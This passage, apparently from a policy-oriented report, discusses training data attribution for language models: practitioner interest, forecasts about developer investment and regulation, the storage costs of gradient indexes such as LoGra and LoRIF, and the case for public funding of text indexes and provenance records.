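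Demand from users is harder to find. In interviews reported in *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), people who work with machine-learning systems mostly liked the idea of attribution, but none used it. The researchers expected the tools to become useful if they were easy to set up. The interviews predate OLMoTrace, which anyone can use with a click, so they are weak evidence of how many people use attribution today.

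Cheng and colleagues expected the leading developers to invest in attribution because it helps them find bad training data, reduce false claims and build smaller models. They did not expect these companies to let the public use it. Publishing training data would give away an advantage over competitors and expose the developer to lawsuits over copyright and privacy, and several benefits to the public, such as payments to authors, would be costs to the developer. They wrote that governments were highly unlikely to require access.

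That last forecast has held so far. The EU and California require summaries of training data, but neither requires developers to run attribution queries for outsiders. It is harder to judge the mid-2024 estimate by Cheng and colleagues that attribution on the largest models would take two to five years to become both efficient and accurate. Efficiency has improved quickly since then, but accuracy on the largest models has not been measured. LoRIF's abstract describes the method as practical at "frontier scale", although its largest test covered only 3.8 million fine-tuning examples.

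### Should the public pay for more?

The best argument for public funding is that one index can serve everyone. Ai2 makes the same case for open models, arguing that other groups have to pay to repeat experiments a company keeps private, while open data and checkpoints remain useful long after the training run. Commercial developers have little reason to build indexes for others, and several research groups, including Chang et al. and Vetter et al., had to leave out work they could not afford. Open corpora are also the only ones on which outsiders can check whether an attribution method works.

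The main objection is that the models of greatest concern were trained on data that isn't public. Defenders can reply that lessons from open models carry over, but the evidence is mixed. SafeTulu worked across three model families, but the most influential kinds of text differed between the corpora that Matlin and colleagues studied. A rule for filtering data seems more likely to transfer than a ranking of documents.

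Methods also improve fast enough to make waiting attractive. In 2024, a LoGra index of the OLMo 2 data would have needed 2,500 TB of storage for a 7-billion-parameter model. Two years later, LoRIF could get a similar tail-patch score with 125 TB. The stored gradients are specific to one checkpoint, and Ai2 has since released Olmo 3 with new data. A text index stays useful much longer, because it remains correct for as long as anyone studies a model trained on that corpus.

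Cheng and colleagues raise a different concern, that better attribution would help developers build more capable models and so might increase the largest risks. They think attribution is most likely to reduce those risks by helping technical safety research, and expect little from its wider effects on society. A funder who shares this concern could still pay for text indexes and provenance records, which probably help capabilities less than a tool for choosing training data would.

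On these numbers, text indexes are the easiest purchase to justify. At the same storage price, an index of Olmo 3's pretraining data would cost about $11,000 a year to keep, and researchers could use it for every contamination check on a widely studied model family. Provenance records cost even less if developers save them at the time. For questions about pretraining, a funder with $350,000 would currently learn more from several controlled pretraining runs than from one gradient index of a whole corpus. Indexing the gradients of a few billion well-chosen tokens would be a cheaper way to test whether the index's rankings lead to better experiments, since the pass over 10 billion tokens costs about $700.
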